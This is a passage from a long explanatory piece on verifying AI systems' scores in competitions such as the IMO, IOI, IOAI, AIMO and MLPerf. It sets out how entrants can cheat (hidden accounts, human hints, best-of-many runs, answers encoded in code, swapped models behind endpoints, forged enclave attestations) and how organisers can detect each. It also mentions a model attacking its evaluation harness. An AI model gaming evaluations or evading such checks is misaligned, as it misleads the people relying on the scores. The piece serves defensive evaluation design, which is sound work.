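Suppose the first submission has an error rate of 30.2%, so the entrant sees 30%. The second has 29.4%, which is not below 29%, so the entrant still sees 30%. The third has 28.6%, which is below 29%, so the entrant sees 29%. The fourth has 28.2%, and the entrant still sees 29%.

With one-point steps, the displayed rate can improve only about 100 times, however many submissions the entrant makes. Between improvements, the entrant learns only that the last attempt was not clearly better. This limits how many different sequences of replies an entrant could see, and so how many systems it could build in response. With fewer possible systems, any of them is less likely to fit the hidden questions by chance.

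The guarantee covers the best system an entrant has submitted so far. After k submissions on n hidden questions, the displayed rate will with high probability differ from that system's true error rate by no more than a constant times

(log(kn)/n)^(1/3).

The Ladder's error bound depends on the number of submissions, k, only through a logarithm. If the organiser instead displays every score almost exactly, an attack can make the error grow in proportion to √(k/n), where n is the size of the test set. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can guarantee an error smaller than the order of √((log k)/n), so it may be possible to improve on the Ladder.

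The bound is loose as a worst-case guarantee. For 200 submissions on 4,000 questions, it is about 15 percentage points before multiplying by the constant factor. It would be useless for an olympiad with six problems.

The practical version does better in tests. It needs no chosen step size, because it compares two submissions question by question and requires an improvement of more than one standard error of the difference. Blum and Hardt call this test mainly a rule of thumb. Under the boosting attack, it kept the displayed score close to the true score, while the score shown by Kaggle's method drifted far from it. Blum and Hardt also replayed 1,785 real submissions from the photograph contest, and the rankings hardly changed. Little overfitting had occurred in that contest, so the replay shows that the Ladder does little harm to an honest contest. The evidence that it protects a contest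 comes from the simulated attack and the proof.

### How entrants could get round the limits

Caps and one-entry rules depend on knowing which entrants are connected. A company could enter through a subsidiary, a start-up it funds or a partner that uses its model, and each could freeze a different version. Two of the private models that Singh and colleagues found came from Nvidia and, according to their own output, were built on Meta's Llama. Nvidia is independent of Meta, but cooperating firms could use the same arrangement to give one model several chances. An organiser can treat companies under common control as one entrant and require all entrants to declare shared owners, staff and base models. Publishing every result helps a little even when a link stays hidden, because the subsidiary's failures also become public, though under another name.

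Undisclosed accounts achieve the same thing more easily, and they also weaken the Ladder. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of hidden questions needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so an organiser facing Baidu's 30 accounts would need about 30 times as many questions. Blum and Hardt offer a stricter variant that runs one Ladder for each place in the ranking instead of one for each team, so opening another account doesn't give an entrant a fresh start. Organisers could also look for accounts that make the same mistakes. But the leading submissions in the photograph contest failed on roughly the same items, so matching errors are a reason to question the entrants but prove little by themselves.

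Splitting the leaderboard into public and private questions limits the damage from hidden accounts but doesn't remove it. A company with 30 accounts can collect far more public feedback than it could with one, and can then choose 30 final entries. It can't tune its answers to the private questions, but it still gets the best of 30 private scores.

None of these rules prevents a company from rehearsing privately. It can train a model on imitations of the problems, and it can also test hundreds of versions on them and enter the best one. This may produce a model specialized for the contest, though it does not inflate the score by luck, because good luck in rehearsal does not carry over to new problems. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena conversations in a small model's final training from zero to 70%, its win rate against a fixed rival on 500 Arena questions rose from 23.5%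 to 49.9%, while its score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, slipped from 66.5% to 65.9%. LMArena objects that another model judged the 500 answers, so the result does not measure success with human voters. The result is still a reason to be wary of treating a contest score as a measure of general ability.

An organiser who cannot tell how many entries belong to one company can hold a second round. The top few frozen entries answer a new set of sealed problems, and only the new scores count. Any luck in a finalist's first-round score does not carry over, however many accounts its owner used, and keeping the number of finalists small limits the effect of luck in the second round. The organiser does need a second set of good secret problems.

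## Watching the contest as it runs

Even with sealed problems and frozen entries, an organiser knows little about what happens between sending out the problems and receiving the answers. An entrant that gets human help or picks the best of a hundred runs submits the same kind of file as an honest entrant. In a supervised run, someone independent of the entrant watches the session or keeps a log of it, so the organiser has some evidence of how the entrant produced the answers.

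### The dispute at the 2025 mathematics olympiad

Nobody supervised the AI systems that attempted the 2025 IMO. The organisers had no regulations for AI entries and no formal agreement with the companies. In an AFP report carried by SpaceDaily, the IMO said companies had "privately tested closed-source AI models on this year's problems". Its president, Gregor Dolinar, welcomed the progress but cautioned the organisers could not verify how much computing power the models had used or whether people had helped them.

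OpenAI published its score first, on 19 July. A volunteer grader complained in a blog post, *IMO 2025* (2025), that an AI company, evidently OpenAI, had announced its score within an hour of the students receiving their medals. Other companies then hurried to publish, and the press wrote about the models instead of the students.

Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, gave the company's side on X. He said the IMO had written about two months earlier to offer a version of the contest in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. OpenAI declined because its model wrote proofs in ordinary language, and according to Brown nobody offered it a contest in that form. Before publishing, OpenAI spoke to a member of the IMO's board, who asked it to wait until after the closing ceremony, and OpenAI did.

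Google DeepMind waited two more days. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, whom Willison quotes, said the company had respected the board's "original request" that all AI laboratories hold their results until independent experts had verified them and the students had received the recognition they deserved.

Both accounts could be true if the board asked some companies to wait longer than one of its members asked OpenAI to wait. Without a written rule, it is hard to say that OpenAI broke one. A short agreement, signed before the contest, that set a publication date would have settled the matter.

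The two scores also had different backing. OpenAI said that three former IMO medallists had marked its proofs. Google had confirmation of its 35 points from Dolinar, who said that IMO graders had found the solutions clear and precise, according to Dawn (2025). His confirmation is better evidence of correct proofs than OpenAI's statement, but it does not show how the model produced them, which he said the organisers could not check.

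Human help can be very hard to spot in a finished proof. When outside researchers used the public version of Gemini 2.5 Pro to solve five of that year's problems, they told it to try induction on the first and analytic geometry on the second. Such hints take seconds to type, and a correct proof by induction doesn't show whether a person or the model chose the method.

### Marking without knowing whose answer it is

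The blog post also complained that, at a dinner after the closing ceremony, employees of a second AI company brought laptops to graders and asked them to mark its model's solutions on the spot. The post does not name the company, so it doesn't show that Google's marks came from such a session. But it calls any claim of "official" grading a misrepresentation at best, because consulting one or two graders is very different from going through the olympiad's own process.

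In that process, graders work from a confidential marking scheme, hear from the team leaders, and discuss doubtful cases with each other so that every student loses the same number of points for the same gap. These steps matter most when a proof is nearly right. A grader working alone at a party must judge how serious a gap is without that help, while an employee of the company waits for the answer.

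Blind grading removes the pressure on graders to favour a particular company. The organiser collects the proofs, replaces the names with codes, and gives each proof to at least two graders who don't know which company submitted it. The entrants should have no contact with the graders until the marks are final.

Even without names on the proofs, graders may recognise the entrants. The proofs OpenAI published in 2025 used an odd, clipped style, while Google's were in polished, typeset English. Anyone who had seen earlier work from both companies could probably have told them apart. An organiser can require a common layout and mix in proofs by students, along with a few that contain known mistakes. If graders pass the flawed proofs, the marking is too generous.

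Blind grading protects marks from favouritism and haste, but it can't reveal whether someone gave the AI a hint or discarded an attempt. Programming contests hardly need blind grading, because a computer runs each submitted program against a fixed set of tests.

### What changed in 2026

The students sat the 2026 exam on 15 and 16 July, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai hosts International Mathematical Olympiad* (2026). This time the companies had to follow the procedure described earlier, with late release of the problems, a deadline, marking by the organisers and a ban on human help.

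RedNote said that its model, dots-note-3.0, was the first large language model to get full marks under the IMO's official judging. Huawei announced the same score for its system, Celia. Seven of the 666 students got full marks, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. The two companies were the first to announce results, and AFP expected others to follow, so readers can't tell from these early announcements how many companies entered and did worse. The IMO's regulations provide for teams from invited countries, so a company's model has to enter under some separate arrangement. Publishing that arrangement, with a list of everyone who accepted it, would let readers see how many entrants did not announce a result.

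Central marking was an improvement on 2025 because companies no longer had to find their own graders. But readers still had to take the entrants' word that they had followed the ban on human help.

Waiting until the students had finished protected the exam from leaks through the companies. It also made the ban harder to police, because by the time the companies started, hundreds of students and their team leaders knew the problems and could discuss solutions.

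Entrants also no longer needed a mathematician to cheat. *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents*, a blog post by the coding-assistant company Cline, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 42 out of 42 on the 2026 problems at a cost of $3.23. A company whose own model had failed could have submitted answers from a rival's model instead. A rule against "human intervention" may not cover this, so the rules should ban all outside help, including other companies' models.

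### Observers at the programming olympiad

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students, tried both supervised and unsupervised AI entries in Sucre, Bolivia, in 2025. According to the minutes of its governing committee (IOI, 2025), staff checked conditions such as the lack of internet access for an onsite entry, but the IOI verified online entries "only by the honour system". The minutes mention two companies entering online, while the president told the general assembly there were four.

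The committee also agreed on what the companies could say afterwards:

- Nobody could publish until a week after the closing ceremony, and the IOI had to approve the wording.
- The onsite company could say that IOI staff had verified that there was no meaningful human interaction.
- Online companies had to say that their runs were "not verified or supervised in any way with regards to human interaction".
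- Both could say that they had followed the students' limits on time and submissions.
- The IOI asked every company to share details of any human interaction.

The labels took the organisers almost no work and showed readers exactly what the IOI had checked. Similar labels would have helped at the 2025 mathematics olympiad, where readers had to work out for themselves what "officially graded" covered. But a label only helps if it is quoted with the score, and a newspaper or an investor can easily leave it out.

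The companies' involvement angered many national delegates, who learned of it late. IOI's *Minutes of the Meetings 27 July 2025* (2025) record an apology from the president and repeated complaints about the lack of transparency. Delegates still favoured an AI contest by 32 to one in a straw poll, with a strong push to allow only onsite entries. The scientific committee, which looks after the problems, wanted companies to bring their hardware to the site so that the IOI could monitor them and enforce the limits. Its stated aim was to leave "no room for cheating", whether through human help or leaked tasks.

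An observer at the site can see who touches the keyboard and confirm that the machine has no network connection. This rules out web searches, use of a stronger model elsewhere, and phone help from a mathematician. But unless someone has checked the files, the observer can't tell whether the machine already holds a huge library of solved problems or a different model from the one the company registered.

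Watching the machine also doesn't prevent leaks before the session. At the IOI, delegation leaders receive the tasks the evening before each contest day to translate them. In 2025 one delegate worried about people with no reason to see the tasks staying in the room, and the officials admitted that this had often been a problem and had no good solution. The technical committee also told leaders not to translate with online AI tools. A leader who pasted a task into a chatbot could have given it to a company that was about to compete.

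Proper supervision takes staff, and a volunteer-run olympiad may have few to spare. On the night before the first contest day in Sucre, the dividers between desks had not arrived, so committee members and local volunteers made them out of cardboard boxes. The next day the power failed for 20 minutes and the generator did not start, but the contest servers had batteries for half an hour. The scientific committee warned that AI entries would mean extra work and said they should go ahead only if they significantly benefited the olympiad.

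In February 2026, the IOI had still not decided whether to hold an AI contest. According to its *Minutes of 9 February to 13 February Meetings* (2026), the president said he intended to hold one at that summer's olympiad in Uzbekistan, and the secretary replied that the committee had not agreed to it. The committee set up a working group, and one member said the group needed a clear plan by June.

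### Live entries from a distance

A remote entry can run at the same time as the human contest, which is stricter than accepting its answers days later. At the 2025 World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), a championship for university teams, Google's system worked in an online environment under the organisers' guidance. It started 10 minutes after the students and had the same five hours. Willison (2025) quotes the company's report that the system solved 10 of the 12 problems.

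OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems. OpenAI said that GPT-5 and an experimental model both wrote solutions, and the experimental model chose which to submit. GPT-5 supplied 11 of the correct answers, and the experimental model solved the last and hardest problem.

A live session leaves less time for outside help, and the organiser can record when each program arrived. But the organiser can't see how many programs the system wrote and discarded, which can greatly affect the result. If a system solves a hard problem in one attempt out of ten, the chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts is correct is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. The system still has to identify a correct program, but in programming it can test its code before submitting.

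Making many attempts isn't cheating if the rules allow it, and a company that sells such a system may well run it the same way for customers. But readers need to know whether "solved in five hours" means one attempt or a thousand in parallel, because the cost of using the system depends on it. Willison was also trying to find out whether the ICPC systems could run the code they wrote, which affects how many wrong programs they could reject before submitting.

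### A format designed for machines

The mathematician Terence Tao, a former IMO gold medallist, explained the underlying problem in a July 2025 Mastodon post that *IMO 2025* recommends. He asked readers to imagine changing the olympiad's rules for a team of students. The students might get several days instead of a few hours, or have their leader rewrite the questions in a more convenient form. They might use textbooks and the internet, work on each problem together, and let the leader submit only the best solution. If things went badly, the whole team could quietly withdraw. Students who would not have won bronze under the normal rules might then win gold.

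Each of these changes has an equivalent in an AI run, and outsiders cannot see many of them. Tao concluded that people should be wary of comparing AI systems with each other or with students unless someone other than the entrants had controlled the method. He also declined to comment on self-reported results from companies that had not disclosed their methods before the contest.

His argument supports a separate format for AI. Copying the students' time limit does little to make a contest fair when one entrant may use a thousand times as much hardware as another. Organisers who write rules for AI can instead limit attempts, tools and cost, and require entrants to record each.

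The International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence (IOAI), where school students build machine learning systems, introduced a separate track for AI models in August 2026. IOAI's published rules give each model two six-hour sessions of three problems each, timed to match the students' rounds. Each company runs its model on its own computers. The model writes code and submits it to Kaggle, which runs every entrant's code on the same type of machine and scores it. A model may make up to 50 submissions per problem.

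People may start the run, but they may not correct, debug or improve anything. IOAI's *AI Model Track* adds that IOAI supplies the starting prompt and a second prompt that the operator can use if the system stops. Operators may watch the output and restart services that fail.

Operators need permission to restart the model, since a network fault shouldn't end a six-hour run. But a dishonest operator who sees the model pursuing a failing approach could also restart it in the hope of a better second try. The organiser should therefore require a log entry for every restart and compare the model's work before and after it.

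IOAI lets entrants use the internet, search tools, multiple agents and private software, but requires them to declare what they use. It also expects them to publish the time taken, the cost in dollars and the number of tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write). This disclosure is more useful than an unenforceable ban, but entrants still report the figures themselves.

Companies that want a medal must also give the jury confidential logs of both sessions in the weeks after the contest. The logs must include timestamps, all model inputs and outputs, every use of a tool, and the work of any subordinate agents. The jury can then check that a submitted program appears in the log before its submission time and that nobody typed in a hint.

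Such a log would be too long for anyone to read in full. Vals AI's *IOI* (2026) reports that Gemini 4 Argon used an average of 8.2 million tokens per test on other programming problems, though much of that is probably the same text that the model reads again at each step. The jury would need software to search for unexplained jumps, and would then have to read those passages itself.

A company that hands over its log weeks later also has time to edit it. An organiser can prevent this with the hash described earlier for sealed problems. Each entrant sends a hash of its complete log within minutes of the session's end, and the jury later checks that the log matches. The hash can't show that the log was truthful to begin with, because a company could give its model secret help on one set of computers while producing a clean-looking log on another.

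The limits on entries are weaker than they look. Each organisation may enter three systems, for a fee after the first, but IOAI counts every department led by a vice-president in a large company as a separate organisation. A company with four such departments could enter 12 systems and make 600 submissions per problem. Entrants can't withdraw after receiving their scores, but they have 48 hours to choose a pseudonym if they are willing to give up a medal. The company could therefore put its name on its best system and hide the other 11. Making companies choose before they see any scores would stop this.

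Only models that the public can download or use can win medals, and only if the jury can reproduce their results. Internal models are ranked but cannot win medals. The rules do not say how close a second run must come to the first. They should define this, because a model that reaches its contest score in half of its runs would fail a single honest check half of the time.

IOAI's page says that several major laboratories had expressed interest, but it lists no entrants or results. Even a full ranking would be less informative than an olympiad score, because IOAI measures each entry against the best AI score on each task and publishes only a percentile. A high place could therefore mean excellent work or a weak field.

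### What each format lets an organiser see

Observers at a contest cannot see what a model learned in training, because training ended before the session began. How much they can see of the run itself depends on the contest's format.

| Contest | Human help | Parallel attempts | Computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | Unseen | Unseen | Unseen |
| IMO 2026 | Banned, but no known check | Unseen | Unseen |
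| ICPC 2025, remote | Unseen, though the session was live | Only submissions seen | Unseen |
| IOI 2025, online | Honour system | Only submissions seen | Unseen |
| IOI 2025, onsite | Staff watched | Only submissions seen | Equipment at the site seen |
| IOAI 2026 | Logs from medal candidates | Submissions seen, the rest in logs | Declared by entrant |

The onsite IOI entry gives the best evidence against human help, and the IOAI logs give the best evidence about attempts. An organiser could get both kinds of evidence by having an observer sit with the machine and keeping the log it writes. This is difficult for the largest commercial models, which may need far more hardware than a company can bring to a school contest.

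### Running the public models again

Someone who doubts a company's score can give the same problems to its public model. This is inexpensive, needs no cooperation from the company, and lets the tester choose the tools and the number of attempts. It has become a common substitute for supervision, but it measures how the public model performs and doesn't show whether the company followed the rules when it earned its score.

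*MathArena* (2025), a project that tests models on newly released competition problems, found that the public models it tried scored below 40% on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), or fewer than 17 points out of 42. OpenAI and Google reported 35 points for models that the public could not yet use. Epoch AI notes that the best public model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved one of the moderately difficult problems when it had four attempts and the testers kept the best. The low scores did not refute the companies' claims, because the companies had used different systems.

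The gap between internal and public models persisted in early 2026. First Proof, a project in which mathematicians set research questions for AI, held a pilot round that February. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reported that the companies' opaque internal efforts did vastly better than their public models. Better models, more computing or human help may explain the difference, and no one can tell which by re-running the public models.

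By the time of the 2026 olympiad, public models could get full marks. Deedy Das, the investor whose results InternetUA reported, gave 42 points to all four of the models he tried. Cline's results are less uniform:

| Model | Best score out of 42 | Price |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42 | $3.23 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 41 | $17.20 |
| Kimi K3 | 35 | $5.13 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 30 | $0.12 |
| GLM 5.2 | 21 | $2.39 |

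The median student scored 16. Kimi K3 got 42 points from Das but 35 from Cline, where it lost three points on the second problem and four on the sixth. The testers may have used different instructions or numbers of attempts, or marked the same kind of gap differently. Neither score came from the IMO's graders. Cline lists each model's best score, so a user may get even fewer than 35 points from a single try.

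Claude Fable 5's result is good evidence of ability because Anthropic released the model in June, before anyone sat the exam. The model could not have seen the solutions, as long as Anthropic had not updated it and the tester gave it no web access. Its score near 42 makes the perfect scores of Huawei and RedNote more plausible, but doesn't show that either company obeyed the rules. It also shows how easily they could have bought the answers.

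Re-runs are more reliable in programming, where a computer marks the answers. Vals AI puts each model in an isolated environment with the materials an IOI contestant receives and no access to the public internet. It withholds the official tests until the attempt is over. Students can submit repeatedly and see their scores, but the models get no such feedback. In November 2026, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra both scored 100% on problems from three olympiads, including that summer's, at average costs of $5.31 and $6.50 per test, respectively.

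An earlier version of this setup let models check their answers with a grading tool. Vals AI has since changed the setup, and it publishes the old and new results separately because they are not comparable. Anyone who re-runs a contest has to make similar choices about the setup, and these can change the same model's score.

A model may also have been trained on the solutions, which is more likely the later it is released. Vals AI says that the 2026 problems came out after the models in its ranking were trained. GPT-6 Astra was available by September, only a month after the olympiad, so readers depend largely on OpenAI for the date its training ended.

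A re-run may be more useful to a customer than the contest itself, since it tests the product on sale. To check an unreleased entry, the organiser has to wait for the company to release it. The organiser could mark the score as unverified until then, and run the model on unpublished problems once it is released. Some contests already have suitable problems. The 2025 IOI, for example, finished with unused backup problems.

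## Running the entrant's model on supervised computers

The surest way to know which system produced an answer is to control the computer that ran it. But a company that sells access to a model won't give the organiser its weights, because anyone who copied them could run the model without paying. The organiser, in turn, doesn't want to send its sealed problems to the company. Unless one side gives way, they need a machine that both trust to keep the weights and the problems secret.

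### Sending the model to the organiser

The simplest answer is for the entrant to hand over its model and code in a container, a bundle with everything a program needs to run. The organiser then runs the container on its own computers with no internet connection. As with the onsite entry at the programming olympiad, this prevents outside help during the run, and every entry gets the same hardware.

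The AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO) Prize, which the trading firm XTX Markets funds and Kaggle hosts, runs entrants' models on supervised computers. Each entry has five hours to solve 50 problems with whole-number answers, which a computer can mark. *Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026) reports that each entry in the third round ran on a single Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. The winners scored 29 in 2024 and 34 in 2025, and the top leaderboard score had reached 46 by April 2026, though that is not a score from the final private ranking. More than 4,000 teams took part in the third round, so running each team's entry once would take about 20,000 hours of chip time.

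Entries may not call outside services, which excludes any model whose owner keeps the weights private. The winner is therefore the best system that fits on the permitted hardware, which may be much weaker than the best system overall. Nitarach notes that when OpenAI and the AIMO organisers tested commercial models on the second round's problems, the models solved all 50, given enough computing power. The best Kaggle entry had solved 34. Readers had more reason to trust the lower score, but it was a poor measure of what the strongest models could do.

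Companies do enter when their commercial secrets lie elsewhere. Nvidia, which sells chips, gave up little by handing over the model that won the second round. It had built the model on Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from Alibaba. Nvidia's *Math Test?* explains that the team trained the model on millions of solutions, most of them written by two larger open models, and used what they learned in one of the company's own products, Llama Nemotron Ultra.

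Results from the third round also show how much cheating an offline run can prevent. Nitarach entered gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, in a system that made eight attempts at each problem and took a weighted vote. The system averaged 39.3. According to an analysis by the contest's hosts, 20 attempts by the same model would include at least one correct answer on about 45 of the 50 private problems. A helper who could recognise the right answer without solving the problem would therefore have added roughly six points.

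Luck still affects scores on fixed hardware. Nitarach ran the same system 21 times, and its score varied from 34 to 42, with a standard deviation of 1.7. The model's answers are partly random, and competition for shared hardware can also affect scores when there is a time limit. Averaging five runs per finalist would reduce the standard deviation to about 0.8 and take only 250 hours of chip time for ten finalists.

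### Answers hidden inside the entry

Cutting the internet connection doesn't help if the entrant has already packed the answers into the container. In 2019 Kaggle hosted a contest for PetFinder.my, a Malaysian pet adoption site, in which teams predicted how quickly each animal would find a home. Kaggle ran the submitted code on hidden test data. But the animals had been listed online, so entrants could find their outcomes outside the contest.

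Vice's *Data Science Community Rocked by Pet Adoption Contest Cheating Scandal* describes how the winning team, BestPetting, obtained the test answers, probably by scraping Kaggle or the adoption site. The team encoded the answers and hid the decoding step in layers of functions with dull names such as "get_dict" and "process". The program used a stolen answer for only one animal in ten, so the result would not look suspiciously good.

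Nobody noticed the cheating for nine months. Benjamin Minixhofer, who had come sixth in the competition, then volunteered to help PetFinder.my use the winning programs. While working out what the code did, he found the stolen answers hidden in it. Kaggle disqualified the team. Minixhofer calculated that without those answers it would have scored about 0.428 and finished around 100th.

Vice reports a winning score of 0.912 out of 1, which is hard to reconcile with the rest of the account. Correcting one prediction in ten should close only about a tenth of the gap to a perfect score, raising 0.428 to just under 0.5. If the one-in-ten figure is right, a modest improvement moved the team from 100th place to first, and a check that looked only for implausible scores could easily have missed it.

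An organiser needs to do more than run the code. Reviewers should trace every data file in the entry to a declared source, then rebuild the model from the declared data and check that it scores about the same. Rebuilding the BestPetting entry this way would have removed its advantage. The strongest check is to run the frozen entry on cases that arose after the deadline, as the Konwinski Prize does.

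Minixhofer wanted Kaggle to make every solution public. The rules required an open-source licence, but a team could comply without publishing its code. Publication would let many more people inspect the code, including losing competitors, who have a good reason to look for cheating. Some newer contests require less than this. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, July 2026) describes plans for a companion contest in which teams predict whether a model will still solve a problem after its details change. The organisers will run containers offline on their own servers, limit the number of submissions and check compliance after the deadline. Each team must also submit a technical report of one or two pages. Such a report would not have exposed BestPetting, so catching similar cheating depends heavily on how closely the checkers read the code.

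Reviewing an entrant's code is less useful when the entry is a large language model, because the answers may be stored in the weights, where nobody can read them. Sculley and colleagues report that every major language model they had tested contained detailed information about the contents of standard Kaggle test sets. Setting new problems protects against this better than any code review.

The organiser also has to secure its own machines. Security Report's *Kaggle fixes vulnerability that disclosed private leaderboard data via API* (2020) describes a fault that exposed private leaderboard data, possibly from as early as November 2019. Kaggle believed that one person had exploited the fault to gain an advantage in a past competition, but it expected most results to stand.

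### How MLPerf's rivals check each other

Some entrants cannot send their systems anywhere because each system is a room full of hardware. MLCommons, an industry association whose members include Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Google, faces this problem with MLPerf, its set of speed tests for AI hardware. Companies run the tests on their own machines, and good results help them sell chips.

MLCommons supplies the program that sends the questions and times the replies, and entrants may not alter it. When it introduced the tests for inference, which means running a trained model, it added compliance tests against particular tricks:

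- A machine could give quick, careless answers while the clock is running and careful ones when someone measures accuracy. One test records a random sample of answers from the timed run and compares them with those from the accuracy run.
- A machine could store its answers and reuse them. Another test sends the same question repeatedly and checks whether the machine becomes much faster than it is on varied questions.
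- Engineers could tune a machine to the exact sequence of questions. The organisers can change the random seed that sets the sequence, and the speed should stay about the same.

Companies submit their code and logs to MLCommons along with their results, and their competitors have several weeks to read them and object before publication. Engineers at a rival chip maker know what the hardware can plausibly do and have an incentive to look for errors. MLCommons also selects a few entries for audit, in which someone else repeats the measurement.

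Cruz and Aji cite MLPerf as a precedent for their language-model contest, and organisers could reuse much of its method. They could supply a common harness, let rivals examine each other's settings and logs, and repeat some runs under supervision. But MLPerf's main category uses models and data that every participant can obtain, so a rival can run the same test on its own computers. In a contest of ability, the entrant keeps its model secret. Competitors could see that the entrant's log looks normal, but without the weights they could not check that the registered model wrote the answers in it.

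### Trusted hardware

Some processors can create an enclave, a protected area whose memory the chip encrypts so that even the computer's owner can't normally read it. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes testing AI models in enclaves so that neither the auditor nor the model's owner has to reveal its secrets to the other. Applied to a contest, the procedure would go as follows:

1. The organiser and the company agree on an evaluation program and publish its source code, so that anyone can calculate its hash.
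2. The computer loads the program into an enclave. The program creates a pair of encryption keys, keeps the private one inside, and gives out the public one.
3. The chip produces an attestation, a signed statement that contains the hash of the loaded program and the new public key. It signs with a secret key that the manufacturer built in, and the manufacturer vouches for that key.
4. Both sides check the signature and compare the hash with the published program. They also include a fresh random number in the exchange, so that nobody can pass off an old attestation as new.
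5. The company encrypts its model with the enclave's public key, and the organiser does the same with the problems. Only the program in the enclave can open either file.
6. The program checks that both files match the hashes that the two sides published earlier. It then runs the model with no network connection and marks the answers.
7. The enclave releases a signed record with the score and the hashes of the program, the model and the problems.

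Readers can check the record without seeing either secret. If people have to do the marking, as with olympiad proofs, the enclave can encrypt the answers so that only the organiser can read them.

The program must isolate any code from the company, because that code can read the problems and could try to send them out. It must also withstand a model that attacks the harness without being told to. Both sides should study the program closely before the contest, because the attestation won't reveal flaws in it.

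*Attestable Audits* describes a prototype that ran standard benchmarks on Meta's open model Llama 3.1. How much an enclave slows a model down depends largely on the hardware. In 2024, Zhu and colleagues tested the H100 in its protected mode and measured a slowdown of less than 7% for typical language-model queries and almost none for the largest models they tried. Most of the delay came from moving encrypted data on and off the chip, which takes up a smaller share of the total time in long computations. A contest could easily tolerate such a delay, but setting up the system is probably harder, because a leading commercial model may need many chips, and the organiser has to verify all of them and protect the connections between them.

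Enclaves also have known weaknesses. *Attestable Audits* acknowledges that the method depends on the hardware's makers, who could sign false statements, as could anyone who stole their keys. Researchers have broken several generations of enclaves, often by tampering with the machine or by inferring secrets from its timing and memory use. In 2025 the TEE.fail attack extracted signing keys from current server processors with equipment that cost less than $1,000. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which a company has if the enclave is in its own data centre. The company could then use a stolen key to sign a record of a run that never took place.

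Moving the machine to an independent data centre removes most of the company's opportunity to tamper with it. The organiser can also accept only chips with current security updates and reject any whose keys the manufacturer has revoked. None of this shows how the company trained its model, so a model that had memorised leaked problems would still receive a valid certificate.

### Mathematical proofs that the model gave the answer

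A proof of inference lets the organiser verify which model produced an answer without trusting the chip. The company publishes a cryptographic commitment to its weights, runs the model on its own computers, and returns each answer with a proof that those weights produced it. The organiser learns nothing about the weights from the proof, and checking it takes far less computation than running the model. The company would have to break the underlying cryptography to forge a proof.

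However, the proof covers only the calculation. The company still receives the problems in readable form and could give them to a mathematician, who might put a hint in the prompt. The proof must therefore also cover the whole input, and the organiser must check that the input contains only the problem and the registered instructions. The company could also run the model 100 times and submit a proof for only the best run. To prevent this, the organiser can supply the random numbers used to generate the model's output.

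The main obstacle is the time it takes to produce a proof. In 2024 a system called zkLLM took just under 15 minutes to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over about 2,000 tokens of text, and the proof took up less than 200 kilobytes. At that rate, proving a million tokens of reasoning would take about five days. The leading models are much larger and can use several million tokens on a hard problem. Newer proof systems are faster, but proving every step of a full contest run by such a model still looks impractical.

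An organiser could ask for proofs of only part of the work. The company would commit to its complete log, and the organiser would then choose passages at random. If the log has 500 passages and the company has tampered with five, an organiser that picks 20 has about an 18% chance of catching at least one. That may deter a company that enters often and has a reputation to lose, but the organiser would still have a good chance of missing a single decisive hint.

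### What an organiser can learn from an endpoint

If the company offers only an endpoint, the organiser can still control everything around it. First Proof's *Third Batch* describes how the project's editorial board tested five systems in October 2026 on ten research problems that mathematicians had solved but not published. Each system was an open-source harness that called publicly available models. The board ran the harnesses itself and allowed one attempt per question with no further interaction. About 30 referees marked the answers without knowing which system had written them, and the project published the logs.

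Supervision prevents a team from discarding bad attempts or adding hints while its system works. The problems still reach the model companies, but First Proof planned to publish them within days anyway. To cheat, a company would have to pick the contest's questions out of its ordinary traffic. An organiser can make that harder by using a normal customer account that doesn't reveal its purpose, although a research-level mathematics problem submitted during the announced week of the test might still stand out.

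A private endpoint that a company sets up for the contest has no other customers, so the company knows that every question comes from the organiser. Cruz and Aji suggest asking a few questions twice to check whether the system has changed. In their example, an endpoint first converts 3/4 to 75% and later to 0.75%, and the harness records the inconsistency separately from the main score.

Repeating questions is easy, but it is a weak test of an honest model whose answers vary. If a model solves a problem in 60% of attempts, then 48% of the time, one of two attempts will succeed and the other will fail. A company that used a stronger model throughout would look more consistent than an honest entrant with a weaker one.

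*Model Equality Testing* (2024) provides a more sensitive method. The tester sends the same prompts many times to both the endpoint and a trusted copy of the model, then measures how similar the replies are as strings of text. If both sources serve the same model, replies from different sources should resemble each other about as much as replies from the same source. The tester rejects the hypothesis that the models are the same if replies from different sources are less alike by more than chance would normally produce.

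A test's power is its chance of detecting a real difference. The best simTple version in *Model Equality Testing* had a median power of 77.4% across a range of alterations, with an average of ten replies per prompt. In 2024, *Model Equality Testing* applied it to 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models and found that 11 gave replies that differed from those of Meta's published weights. These differences don't prove cheating, because the test also responds to quantization, in which a provider stores the weights less precisely to save money, and to other technical changes.

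*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the same test to "shadow APIs", endpoints that resell access to well-known models. It examined eight model configurations from three resellers. One reseller's supposed GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 both differed from the official models on mathematics and science questions, and a separate method for identifying models gave results that agreed. The threshold was 5%, so an organiser who ran 20 such tests on endpoints serving the correct models should expect about one false alarm. The paper also warns that passing doesn't prove the operator is serving the right model, since the test covers only the sampled replies.

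When an entrant's model is unreleased, the organiser has no trusted copy to compare with the entrant's endpoint. The organiser can compare the endpoint's replies before and during the contest, which may reveal a sudden change, but this will not detect another system that has been answering from the start.

A company can also cheat on only a few questions. If it sends one question in ten to another system, the average difference in the replies is a tenth as large as if it sent them all, and the test needs roughly 100 times as many replies to detect it. An olympiad has only six problems, and a company could let the registered model answer every test prompt and intervene only on the hardest problem. Mixing in unused problems of similar difficulty would force the company to give its extra help on those as well.

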